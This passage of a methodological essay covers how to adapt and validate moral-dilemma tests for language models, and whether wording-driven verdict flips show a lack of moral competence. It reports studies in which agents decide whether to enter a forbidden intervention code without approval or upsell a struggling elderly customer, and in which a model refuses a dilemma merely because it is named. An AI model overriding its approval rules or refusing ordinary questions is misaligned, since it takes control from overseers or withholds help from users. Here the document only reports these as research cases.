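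Another common check is back-translation, in which someone translates the new version back into the original language and the researchers compare the two original-language texts. Behr and Hanke (2019) consider back-translation especially problematic when it is the only check. In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr compared it with native speakers' checks of the translation itself. Back-translation uncovered some problems, but it also raised false alarms and missed many others.

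Back-translation can miss real errors and flag harmless differences. A German translator might render "Should you pull the lever?" as "Sollst du den Hebel ziehen?", which a reader could take to mean "Has someone told you to pull it?" A back-translator would probably still write "Should you pull the lever?", so the researchers would miss the mistake. But "permissible" might come back as "allowed", and they would spend time on a difference that doesn't matter.

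Musa and colleagues combined the two approaches for their German version of the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Two people translated it independently, the team reconciled their versions, and a third person who didn't know the English items translated the result back into English. But they collected no pilot data, so they will learn only in the main study whether an item confuses people. There is also little evidence that one translation procedure works better than another. Behr and Hanke pointed to a lack of data on translation methods and were planning an experiment to compare them.

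Reviewers should then check each new dilemma against the list of protected facts and mark each fact as stated, implied, missing or contradicted. They should not know the model's verdicts, since a reviewer who knows that a verdict changed will look harder for a fault.

Human review can remove many test items. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, had GPT-4 write 1,142 scenarios in which one action was supposed to be clearly better. They removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios, then had three people judge each of the rest. This left 687 scenarios, a loss of 40 percent.

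Reviewers should check all 200 rewritten dilemmas, because a sample could miss the faulty ones. If ten of the dilemmas had lost a fact in rewriting, reviewers who checked 50 at random would have a 5 percent chance of missing all ten, and those ten could account for a quarter of the 40 changed verdicts.

### Step 3: Measure self-disagreement in both versions

Researchers should run each version at least twice, because the new wording may make the model's answers less consistent than the old wording did. Lin advises against relying on a temperature of zero. Answers can still vary at that setting because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic, changes to the provider's equipment and unannounced updates to the model. Some research software stores replies and returns the stored copy when it receives the same prompt again. Researchers need to switch this feature off, because it would make the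 model's answers look perfectly consistent.

The number of runs needed depends on the claim being tested. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, or repeating the test until the estimate is precise enough. If two runs disagree on 8 percent of dilemmas, randomness between runs gives a single run's average over 200 dilemmas a standard error of only 1.4 percentage points. But estimating the acceptance rate for one dilemma to within 20 percentage points takes about 24 runs if the model's answers are evenly split.

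Comparing flips with self-disagreement also gives a measure of how far the new version moved the model. Let p be the probability that the model accepts a certain sacrifice in the original version, and q the probability in the new one. If the runs are independent and there are only two verdicts, then

flip rate − self-disagreement = average of (p − q)²,

where self-disagreement is the average for the two versions. If it is 8 percent in both, the right-hand side is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12.

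A value of 0.12 could mean that the model completely reversed its verdict on 24 dilemmas and did not change on the others. It could also mean that the model's acceptance rate went from 85 percent to 15 percent, or the reverse, on 49 dilemmas. Two runs of each version cannot distinguish these cases, but ten or twenty could.

### Step 4: Vary one thing at a time, in every combination

An adapted test often changes several things at once. If the researcher's plain-language version also replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", she would need a crossed design, which tests every combination of the changes. The acceptance rates in the table are invented.

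| | "Case 1" and "Case 2" | "(A)" and "(B)" |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 50% | 60% |
| Plain wording | 50% | 40% |

The two changes interact, so neither has a single effect that a researcher could subtract from the score. The plain wording makes no difference with the case labels but lowers acceptance by 20 points with the letters. The letters raise acceptance by 10 points in the original wording and lower it by 10 in the plain wording. Someone who compared only the original test with the fully changed one would see acceptance drop from 50 to 40 percent and might blame the plain wording.

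The researcher should run all the combinations in mixed order over the same days, so that the effect of a model update isn't mistaken for an effect of wording. The number of combinations grows quickly. Five changes with two settings each make 32 combinations, which require 32,000 answers for 200 dilemmas and five runs. The researcher can still estimate the main effects from a carefully chosen subset, but won't be able to separate some of the interactions from one another.

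A single change to a test can alter several features at once, and testing the changes in every combination does not separate the effects of those features. For example, if the plainly worded version is also shorter, the researcher needs another version that is short but not plainly worded.

### How MoralChoice averages over question forms

Scherrer and colleagues used a crossed design to score their survey, MoralChoice. The survey has 687 clear-cut scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Each scenario offers two actions, and the researchers presented it in six forms, combining three ways of asking the question with both orders of the actions. They gave each form to 28 models, five times for clear-cut scenarios and ten times for ambiguous ones, always in a fresh conversation.

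A set of rules assigned each reply to one of the actions. The share of valid replies that favoured an action estimated its probability in that form. Scherrer and colleagues then averaged over the forms:

marginal action likelihood = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆p₆,

where p₁ to p₆ are the probabilities of the action in the six forms and w₁ to w₆ are weights that add up to 1. They gave every form the same weight.

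An average of 0.5 can mean that the model is undecided or that its choice depends on the form of the question. To distinguish these cases, the researchers used entropy, which for two actions runs from 0 (always the same choice) to 1 (an even split). They calculated the average entropy of the model's choices within a form and, separately, how much its choices differed between forms.

| | Probability of the first action in the six forms | Average | Uncertainty within forms | Inconsistency between forms |
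|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided model | 0.5 in all six | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Form-driven model | 1 in three, 0 in three | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the last two columns always add up to the entropy of the average, so they divide the total uncertainty into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from the question.

Separating uncertainty within each question form from inconsistency between forms helped explain why several of the smallest models were unusually uncertain overall on the clear-cut scenarios. Three small OpenAI models were sure of their answers within each form but changed them between forms. Small models from Google and BigScience, a research collaboration, were consistent between forms but unsure in all of them. Rewriting the question might help with the OpenAI models but would probably do little for the others.

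With few runs per form, chance alone can make a model look somewhat inconsistent. An undecided model whose answers don't depend on the form would have an expected inconsistency of about 0.14 with five runs per form and 0.06 with ten. Scherrer and colleagues set their threshold for inconsistent models at 0.4, so chance probably didn't change many of their classifications, but smaller differences between models could be noise.

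Their estimate also depends on the weight given to each way of asking, as they acknowledge. Suppose a model chooses an action with probability 0.9 in two ways of asking and 0.3 in a third. Weighting the three equally gives an average of 0.70. If 80 percent of users asked in the third way, weighting by use would give 0.42, and the model would choose the other action more often than not.

The method handles refusals less well. If a model gave no valid answer in some form, the researchers entered a probability of 0.5. A model that always chose the first action in three forms and always refused in the other three would therefore score 0.75, as if it had doubts about the action. But the researchers published the share of refusals and invalid answers, so readers can see where this might matter.

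### Dividing the variance among item, version, run and model

When several models take several versions of the test, the researcher can also estimate how much of the variance in their verdicts comes from each source. Psychologists call this generalisability theory. In the invented figures below, a verdict counts as 1 if the model accepts the sacrifice and 0 if it refuses.

| Source | Variance | What a large value would mean |
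|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.010 | Some models accept more sacrifices than others |
| Item | 0.080 | Models agree that some sacrifices are more acceptable |
| Version | 0.001 | The new version moves all models in the same direction |
| Model × item | 0.060 | Models disagree about particular dilemmas |
| Model × version | 0.004 | The new version moves some models more than others |
| Item × version | 0.015 | Particular dilemmas shift in all models |
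| Model × item × version | 0.040 | Particular dilemmas shift in particular models |
| Run | 0.040 | A model changes its verdict on an identical prompt |

These figures match the running example. The run variance is half the 8 percent self-disagreement, and the four rows that involve the version add up to 0.060, half the excess flip rate of 0.12.

The table shows what would make a ranking of models more trustworthy. For I items, V versions and R runs, the error variance of a model's average score, compared with other models' scores, is

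When every model answers the same items in the same versions, the error variance for comparing their average scores is (model × item) / I + (model × version) / V + (model × item × version) / (I × V) + run / (I × V × R). Each numerator is a variance component, and I, V and R are the numbers of items, versions of each item, and runs of each version. Adding runs reduces only the last term. Adding items reduces every term except model × version, which shrinks only when more versions are added.

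With 200 dilemmas, one version and one run, the error variance is 0.0047. Real differences between models have a variance of 0.010, so they make up 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0047), or 68 percent, of the variance in scores. Running every dilemma ten times raises this share only to 69 percent, while running four versions once each raises it to 88 percent. This is because most of the error comes from models reacting differently to the version, and repeating the same version cannot average that out.

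Estimating these components requires many models. With only five, the estimate of the model × version component would be very imprecise. The calculation also assumes that the versions are a representative sample of all acceptable wordings, and this assumption fails if one person wrote them all in the same style.

Separating the variance between items from the variance between runs keeps researchers from treating repeated runs as independent answers, even when they test a single model. Lin asks researchers to report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between items. If the acceptance rate is 50 percent and two runs of the same item disagree 8 percent of the time, the correlation is 0.84. Ten runs of 200 dilemmas then give 2,000 answers, but they estimate the average acceptance rate only about as precisely as 234 independent answers would.

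### Step 5: Compare the items and the scores

Because the same model answered both versions, the researcher can use a paired test such as McNemar's, which compares how many verdicts changed in each direction. In the example, 20 verdicts changed from acceptance to refusal and 20 changed the other way, so there is no sign of an overall shift. If 30 had changed one way and 10 the other, the flip rate would be the same, but the average would have moved by 10 points, which would rarely happen by chance.

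Finding no significant difference does not establish that the averages are equal. With one run of each version, the 95 percent interval for the change in the average across dilemmas of this kind is about plus or minus 6 points, which is wider than the five-point margin from Step 1. Ten runs of each version would narrow it to just under plus or minus 5 points. If the claim concerns only these 200 dilemmas, one run of each already gives an interval of about plus or minus 4 points.

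Finding which individual dilemmas shifted requires more data. Testing 200 dilemmas at the usual 5 percent threshold could produce up to ten false alarms. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would miss a dilemma that went from nine acceptances in ten runs to two in ten. A researcher with 20 models can instead look for dilemmas that shift in the same direction in most of them. If the models are not closely related, such a pattern would be evidence of differential item functioning rather than a quirk of one model.

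A researcher who finds that responses to an item have shifted after adaptation still has to explain why. Lin describes a test of social understanding that GPT-4 failed when asked whether a character knew something, but passed when asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know. It had failed because it didn't commit to an answer without near-certainty. Responses to a moral dilemma could shift for the same reason if the new version demands a firmer answer.

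With enough respondents, multi-group factor analysis can test directly whether loadings and intercepts are equal across groups. Musa and colleagues plan to recruit about 1,200 people and expect to keep at least 1,000. They will look for the best factor structure in a random half of the sample and test it in the other half, which guards against overfitting.

Such an analysis can require a lot of adjustment, as Rudnev and colleagues found with their scale of beliefs about good and evil as real forces. The scale originally had eight statements, but the analysis failed in many of their 28 cultural groups, so they dropped the three reversed statements and kept five. When they let the loadings of two of these differ between groups, the fit index was 0.982, close to the 0.992 without any constraints. It fell to 0.934 when they required equal intercepts for the other three.

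In the end, the researchers accepted comparisons of averages using a method that tolerates small differences in loadings and intercepts and exempts some statements. This result supports comparing the construct levels estimated by the statistical model, but not the raw averages, which the exempted statements can still distort. Dropping the reversed statements also meant that a habit of agreeing with everything could raise scores.

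Studies of language models, which have far fewer independent respondents, will usually have to rely on paired tests.

### Step 6: Check the scores against something outside the test

Even when two versions of a test are comparable, researchers need to check that the scores predict something measured separately from the test. Musa and colleagues specified their predictions in advance. For example, they expect more conservative respondents to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity, with correlations of at least 0.15.

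For models, the best criterion is usually behaviour. If the 200 dilemmas are meant to measure willingness to harm a few people for the benefit of many, the researcher could ask models to draft a hospital's rules for a ventilator shortage. People who do not know the test scores would then rate how far each draft sacrifices some patients for others. A second set of yes-or-no dilemmas would be a poor criterion, because a habit of answering yes would raise both scores. Agreement with human answers is also not enough. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that models often match human moral standards on tests, but concludes that such results need not reflect stable moral beliefs.

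The original and adapted versions should predict the criterion equally well, but this is hard to show with few models. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69. Musa and colleagues calculated that they needed 571 people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, which is more than the number of independent models available.

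An experiment could provide evidence that correlations cannot. Lin cites a stricter account of validity, which requires that the property exist in the respondent and that changes in it cause changes in the score. The researcher could train copies of an open model to give more weight to outcomes, using material unlike her dilemmas, and test each copy on both versions. If scores rose on one version but not the other, the two versions would differ in their loadings. If scores rose equally on both, that would be good evidence that both scores depend on the same property, though only in that model.

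### Step 7: Report the spread and the conditions

The report should give the score for every version, the lowest, highest and mean scores, the flip rate and self-disagreement, because a single average leaves out most of what the earlier steps revealed. It should also list refusals and unclear replies separately for each version. If the model refused 20 more dilemmas in the new version than in the old one, the average of the remaining answers might be stable only because the model refused the dilemmas on which its answer would have changed.

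Lin's list of the minimum details to report covers the provider, exact model version, query dates, temperature and similar settings, full prompts, raw replies, code and any departures from the plan. Scherrer and colleagues recorded when they queried each model, which helps others judge whether an unannounced update could explain a difference between two studies.

Publishing the verdict on each item matters most because it lets other researchers recalculate how often verdicts flipped, try a different treatment of refusals and look for shifts that the original researchers missed.

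### Which claims the 200 dilemmas support

The researcher's results support some of her possible claims and leave others open.

| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts about half of these 200 sacrifices in both wordings | Yes | It accepted 100 in each, with a margin of about 4 points |
| Its acceptance rate for dilemmas of this kind differs by less than five points between the wordings | Not yet | The margin is about 6 points with one run of each |
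| It accepts the sacrifice in dilemma 17 | Not from one verdict | One in five verdicts differed between versions |
| It accepts more sacrifices when more lives are at stake | Unknown | The unchanged total could hide a change |
| It accepts more sacrifices than another model | Unknown | She tested only one model |
| It is utilitarian | No | Nothing outside the test supports this reading |

The claim about the number of lives could fail badly even if the average acceptance rate stayed the same. Suppose accepting would save two people in half the dilemmas and ten in the other half, and the model accepts 50 of each 100 in the original version. If all 20 changes towards acceptance were in the ten-person dilemmas, and all 20 changes towards refusal were in the two-person dilemmas, the new acceptance rates would be 70 percent for ten people and 30 percent for two. The number of lives would then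 have a large effect on the model's answers in the new version, after having none in the original.

Dropping the 40 dilemmas that flipped would not leave 160 stable ones. About 16 flips would be expected from chance alone, and some dilemmas on which the model's verdict varies from run to run will have received the same verdict twice by luck, so a new run would produce flips among the 160 as well. The shorter test would also contain mostly easy cases, so its average would describe a narrower set of dilemmas.

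### When to convert scores and when to keep the tests separate

If a new version is uniformly harder or easier, researchers can sometimes convert its scores to the old scale. The simplest method matches the averages and the spreads of a group that took both versions:

converted score = original mean + (original SD / new SD) × (new score − new mean).

Suppose 30 models average 50 on the original version, with a standard deviation of 10, and 44 on the new version, with a standard deviation of 8. A score of 52 on the new version then converts to 50 + (10 / 8) × (52 − 44) = 60 on the original scale.

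This formula produces a number for any two tests, even unrelated ones, so the researcher first has to show that the versions measure the same construct and order the models in nearly the same way. If the two scores correlate at 0.95, the differences between the converted scores and the actual original scores will have a standard deviation of about 3 points. At 0.71, the correlation Choi and colleagues found between the short and full forms of the Defining Issues Test, the standard deviation would be nearly 8 points. A conversion with errors that large might be adequate for comparing large groups, but not for estimating a single model's original score.

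The formula for converting scores between the original and adapted tests must also work for models that weren't used to derive it. Researchers can check this by deriving the formula from some developers' models and applying it to other developers' models. If a new wording raises scores for one developer's models and lowers them for another's, no single formula will work for both. A formula derived from human scores may also fail for models, because the new wording may affect people and models differently. Researchers with only one model cannot derive a formula, because its average scores on the two versions don't show how the versions differ for models that have more or less of what the test measures.

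In the example, the averages already match, so a conversion would leave the score as it was and restore none of the 40 changed verdicts.

Some versions should count as separate tests from the start. If the rewriting adds or removes a morally relevant fact, respondents are answering different questions. A version that states the moral problem cannot share a scale with one that leaves the respondent to notice it, however well the scores correlate. The same holds if the items group into different constructs in the two versions, or if the size and direction of the score shift between versions vary from model to model. Each test then needs its own name, comparison scores and outside criterion. Researchers can still rank models within either test, but they cannot convert a score on one into a score on the other.

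## What a changed answer shows about moral reasoning

A researcher who rewrites 200 dilemmas and sees 40 verdicts change can treat the changes as a problem with the test. She can also treat them as a finding about the model, because a model that accepts a sacrifice in one wording and refuses it in another seems to be responding to something other than the people at risk. The argument behind this reading has three premises and a conclusion:

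1. A competent moral reasoner does not change its verdict when only morally irrelevant features change.
2. Only morally irrelevant features changed between the two versions.
3. The model's verdict changed.
4. Therefore, the model is not a competent moral reasoner.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, apply an ambitious version of this argument to AI agents, models that take actions as well as answer questions. They placed nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In the first, the agent monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. An engineer asks it to enter an intervention code, which its instructions forbid without a manager's approval. In the second, a technical-support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade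 to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because they can't afford it. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks about its data policies, and the agent can answer directly or just link to a web page.

Each scenario had five paraphrases and five levels of stakes, and every model faced each combination 100 times. Rewording a scenario without changing the stakes changed how often a model took the action by as much as 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently in all three scenarios. Libert and colleagues suggest that such agents are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply", where alignment means getting AI systems to follow human values, norms or intentions.

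### People change their answers too

If one irrelevant influence proved incompetence, as the first premise implies, hardly anyone would count as competent. People's moral verdicts shift with framing, and expertise in philosophy does not seem to prevent this. In *A moral Turing test*, participants were also less likely to agree with a moral justification if they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. But some may have guessed that an AI wrote it because they disliked the argument, so the belief did not necessarily cause the disagreement.

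The published percentages cannot settle whether people change their answers less than models do, as a defender of the argument could claim. The 50-point gap between the two wordings of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem compares two groups of people who each answered once, while the 99-point gap comes from repeated runs of one model. If each person had a settled answer to each wording, at least half of them would have chosen differently under the other wording. Each of those people would be comparable to a model whose answers shift by 100 points.

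The size of a model's largest swing therefore does not distinguish it from people. The share of dilemmas on which it swings might, but researchers would have to give people the same versions of the dilemmas to find out. Neither Libert and colleagues nor van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this.

A changed verdict may also be a slip. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in a particular situation. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar and can usually correct the mistake. Researchers could check for something similar in a model by showing it both versions of a dilemma and asking whether the difference matters. If the model answers that it doesn't and gives both versions the same verdict, it has at least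 some of the knowledge that its first answers did not reflect.

This objection works well against moderate flip rates, such as the 7.5 percent of verdicts that changed after surface edits to Reddit posts. But Oh and Demberg found that, with lettered options, Llama 2 7B did no better than chance at choosing an outcome that killed nobody over one that killed people. The objection is weak against that result because none of the framing effects in people described above involves a choice that easy.

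### Changes that carry evidence

The second premise fails when an edit gives the respondent a reason to think differently about the case. A change of narrator can do this, as can an added remark about who was to blame. Paraphrases need checking for the same reason. Libert and colleagues kept every number constant and intended to preserve every morally relevant feature, but rewriting a whole scenario can change its emphasis. If one paraphrase made the engineer sound more desperate, an agent could reasonably infer that the leak was worse.

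One way to judge whether a feature is irrelevant is to ask whether anyone would mention it when defending the verdict. Someone might say, "I trusted the account more because an outsider gave it," but nobody would justify insider trading by pointing out that the company was called Phoenix Asset Management and not WhiteStone. So this objection does not apply to Llama 3.3's response to company names, or to verdicts that change with the labels or order of the options.

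### Dilemmas that permit either verdict

Even an irrelevant change can alter a verdict without causing an error. Someone choosing between two equally good charities may give to one today and switch to the other tomorrow for a trivial reason.

Many flips do occur on close cases. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) gave MoralChoice scenarios to Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, and reversed the order of the two actions. The model changed 14.3 percent of its verdicts on the 680 ambiguous scenarios and 1.2 percent on the 587 clear-cut ones, so about 93 percent of the changes were on ambiguous scenarios. The objection also applies to the three scenarios that Libert and colleagues used, which they deliberately wrote to have two defensible options.

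Verdicts that are each permissible can still form an objectionable pattern. Suppose a hospital committee repeatedly has to choose between two patients with equal claims to one bed. Either choice is acceptable each time, but if the committee always picks the top file from an alphabetical pile, over a year it will treat patients with names like Young unfairly.

The objection also does not support claims about what a model values. If reversing the order of the options reverses the verdict, the verdict is not evidence that the model prefers either action, even if both are permissible.

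Libert and colleagues score models on decisiveness, and a model that acts in half of its runs scores badly. This is a problem in close dilemmas, where a fair lottery between two equal claims would also lead a model to act half the time. They object that such a model is unpredictable and treats identical cases in opposite ways. That is a good reason not to put it in charge of a chemical plant, but it doesn't show that the model has misunderstood the dilemma.

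### Refusals that are not verdicts

The third premise requires two verdicts. If a phrase triggers a safety refusal, the model has given only one. Refusals account for most of the change in o3-mini's answers to the footbridge case, because the model usually refused when the prompt only named the case. The objection does not apply to all of GPT-4o's answers to the switch case, because some changed from no to yes when the prompt described the case.

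Whether to count refusals also depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the chemical scenario, Libert and colleagues treat waiting for human input as a decision because waiting has consequences too. That makes sense for studying how the agent will behave, but if the question is how it reasons, an agent that waits because it respects the manager's authority differs from one that waits because the word "chemical" triggered a refusal.

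### From one dilemma to the whole model

Some results hold despite all of these objections. When changing a company's name affects how often a model breaks the law, the morally relevant facts alone did not determine the model's decision. However, this shows that only for one scenario, while the argument's conclusion is about the model in general.

That step calls for caution because Libert and colleagues found that a model's success in one scenario did not predict its success in another, so failure in one is probably a poor guide too. Three jobs, each with a single decision under time pressure, are enough to show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on wording, but too few to support a conclusion about whether alignment can apply to such agents at all. An agent that is erratic on close dilemmas might still reliably follow human norms in the far more common cases where the norms are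 clear.

### Stable answers without better judgment

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating stable answers as a sign of competence. In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which stability improved without an improvement in moral judgment. They had hoped that rewarding a model for good moral arguments would also improve its judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked a formal summary of each dilemma to confirm that either of two duties could be fulfilled, but not both.

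Gemma-4 4B then wrote eight answers to each dilemma from each of five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. It compared each set of eight in pairs, judging which answer was better argued. It made each comparison in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made answers like the winning ones more likely, regardless of whether their verdicts were correct.

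The table shows how the model did before and after this training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed with the order of the options, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Verdicts that changed with the order of the options, clear-cut scenarios | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
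| Identified the moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The third row comes from 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice, each in its original form and in a version told from the other side. A model that judged the quarrel itself would usually side with one narrator and against the other. Siding with both can be right if neither did anything wrong, but that is unlikely to explain a rate near 45 percent. Training halved the order effect on ambiguous scenarios but left the rate of siding with both narrators almost unchanged.

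The fables are weaker evidence about moral judgment because finding the lesson of an allegory is partly a reading task, and only one lesson per fable counts as correct. The drop of 3.1 points is probably not due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 4.8 points. Even so, it is stronger evidence that judgment failed to improve than that it got worse.

The size of the increase in accepted framings is also uncertain. The model scored its own replies for this measure, and when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a larger Gemma model score them, the figure rose from 54.3 percent before training to 58.6 percent after. Both models' scores showed an increase, but they often differed on individual replies.

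Even the gain in consistency has other possible explanations. The model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some verdicts would have changed if the same prompt had been run again. Training made its answers more decisive, which would reduce these random changes as well as any real effect of order. The gain appeared only when the model gave verdicts. When it compared pairs of arguments written by people, the share of preferences that changed with the order of the arguments rose from 29.9 to 38.5 percent.

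Greater consistency was also possible without training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four randomly chosen example answers in the prompt, the untrained model changed only 4.3 percent of its verdicts on ambiguous scenarios. On clear-cut scenarios, the rate rose to 4.4 percent.

The experiment used one small model and trained it once in each setup. Two variants, one with invented dilemmas instead of literary ones and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, likewise made verdicts steadier without improving judgment. Larger models might respond differently. The experiment shows that consistency can improve without better judgment, but not how often this happens.

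### Tests in which the answer should change

A test that includes only irrelevant changes cannot distinguish a model that judges carefully from one that ignores the story. Julia Haas and colleagues addressed this problem in a roadmap for testing models' moral competence, published in *Nature* in February 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes the roadmap and includes comments from one of its authors, the philosopher Joshua May.

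The roadmap separates moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A model that gets familiar cases right for the wrong reasons may fail on new ones. Haas and colleagues argue that evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but he believes future ones might.

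Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to testing for moral reasoning, the first of which they call the facsimile problem. Libert and colleagues summarise it as the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without any stable commitments. Models have also been trained on the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues call for unusual new cases that a model cannot answer from memory.

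The second obstacle is that a moral verdict depends on many considerations, and a competent judge must tell the relevant ones from the irrelevant ones. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but most people accept it as part of planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A test should therefore include both kinds of change, and only the relevant ones should affect the verdict. OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news article, adds that the roadmap proposes changing one detail per version, such as the age of the person affected or the relationship between the people involved.

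The invented results below show why both kinds of change are necessary.

| Model | Verdicts changed after irrelevant edits | Verdicts changed after relevant edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same verdict | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reacts to any new wording | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Follows the moral facts | 5% | 80% | 75 |

Ranking the models by the first column alone would put the one that always gives the same verdict above the one that follows the facts. Subtracting the first column from the second gives zero for all three models that ignore the moral content, whether or not their answers are stable.

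Changes that should alter a moral verdict are harder to identify than changes that shouldn't, because moral theories disagree about which differences matter. For example, they disagree about whether the difference between the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem should change the verdict.

Libert and colleagues avoid this disagreement in two ways. In some versions, they add facts that make everyone agree on what to do. For example, the manager approves the intervention at the chemical site, or there is no immediate need for one. An agent that still picks the option nobody wants has failed on almost any moral view. This is a strong test, and a model that always waits would fail the version in which the manager approves.

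Their other method raises the stakes of a scenario step by step. For example, the price of the customer's upgrade rises from a trivial fee to half a monthly pension. As the price rises, a model may keep its verdict or switch once, but it should not go back and forth. This test is weaker because a model that ignores the price passes it. A model that recommends the upgrade more often as it becomes less affordable also passes, because the measure accepts consistent movement in either direction. To exclude this second model, the researchers would have to specify which direction is right, and few people would object to that in this scenario.

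The roadmap's third obstacle is pluralism, the fact that moral norms differ between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need to work together to develop tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that one model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. A changed verdict may be what the user asked for if the prompt names a standpoint, but if the model adopts a different standpoint because the option labels changed, the user cannot tell which standpoint produced the answer.

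### Judging the reasons as well as the verdict

Two models can give the same verdicts on every version of a dilemma, but for different reasons. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that evaluations should therefore examine reasons too. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. All but one evaluated verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as the judgments of paid online workers. Only 33 asked for justifications, and 27 assessed their quality. None checked whether a justification was the real basis of the verdict.

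Snoswell and colleagues argue that a single right answer is the wrong standard for most complex moral questions, because reasonable people disagree about them. Averaging people's answers doesn't solve the problem, since different ways of combining them give different results and the combined judgments can contradict one another. They propose that models should be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect each other to be. A reasonable agent gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar situations consistently, and makes only reasonable mistakes.

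On this account, inconsistency counts against a model but is only one of four considerations. A model might give good reasons for different verdicts on a close dilemma, or irrelevant reasons for a verdict that never changes.

According to Snoswell and colleagues, a justification is valuable only if its considerations would count equally in similar cases, because this consistency lets other people predict and trust the agent. Researchers can test this by changing the fact a model gives as its reason. Suppose an agent at the chemical site says it is waiting because the manager hasn't approved the intervention. If it still waits after the manager approves, with everything else unchanged, its explanation was at best incomplete. The agent may have had a second reason it didn't mention, so researchers should ask for all its reasons before making the change.

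The Google DeepMind experiment suggests that scoring how good an argument sounds is much less informative. When Gemma-4 4B preferred the same argument in both orders, it agreed with people about which of the two was better 78.5 percent of the time, and 93.3 percent of the time when people's preference was strongest. Yet training on its preferences did not improve its moral judgment. The training made it use "must" and "should" more often in its answers and "because" less often.

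Snoswell and colleagues hope that good examples of moral reasoning could help train a verifier, a model that recognises sound reasoning, and that the verifier could then help train better reasoners. The DeepMind result is a reason for caution about this plan but doesn't test it directly, because Gemma-4 4B judged its own arguments without first being trained on expert examples.

A model can also give poor reasons because of how researchers ask the question. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent papers have overstated how badly models do, because open-ended questions don't draw out everything a model could say. When leading models instead wrote rubrics listing the points a good analysis of a case should cover, they included 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in rubrics written by people.

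This is good evidence that the models can identify most of the relevant considerations when asked to list them, but weaker evidence that they would notice those considerations while doing something else. Kilov and colleagues tried to measure this second ability with stories full of irrelevant detail. A model could list child neglect in a rubric for the story of Ethan's visit but fail to mention the thin children when asked only what Ethan should do next.
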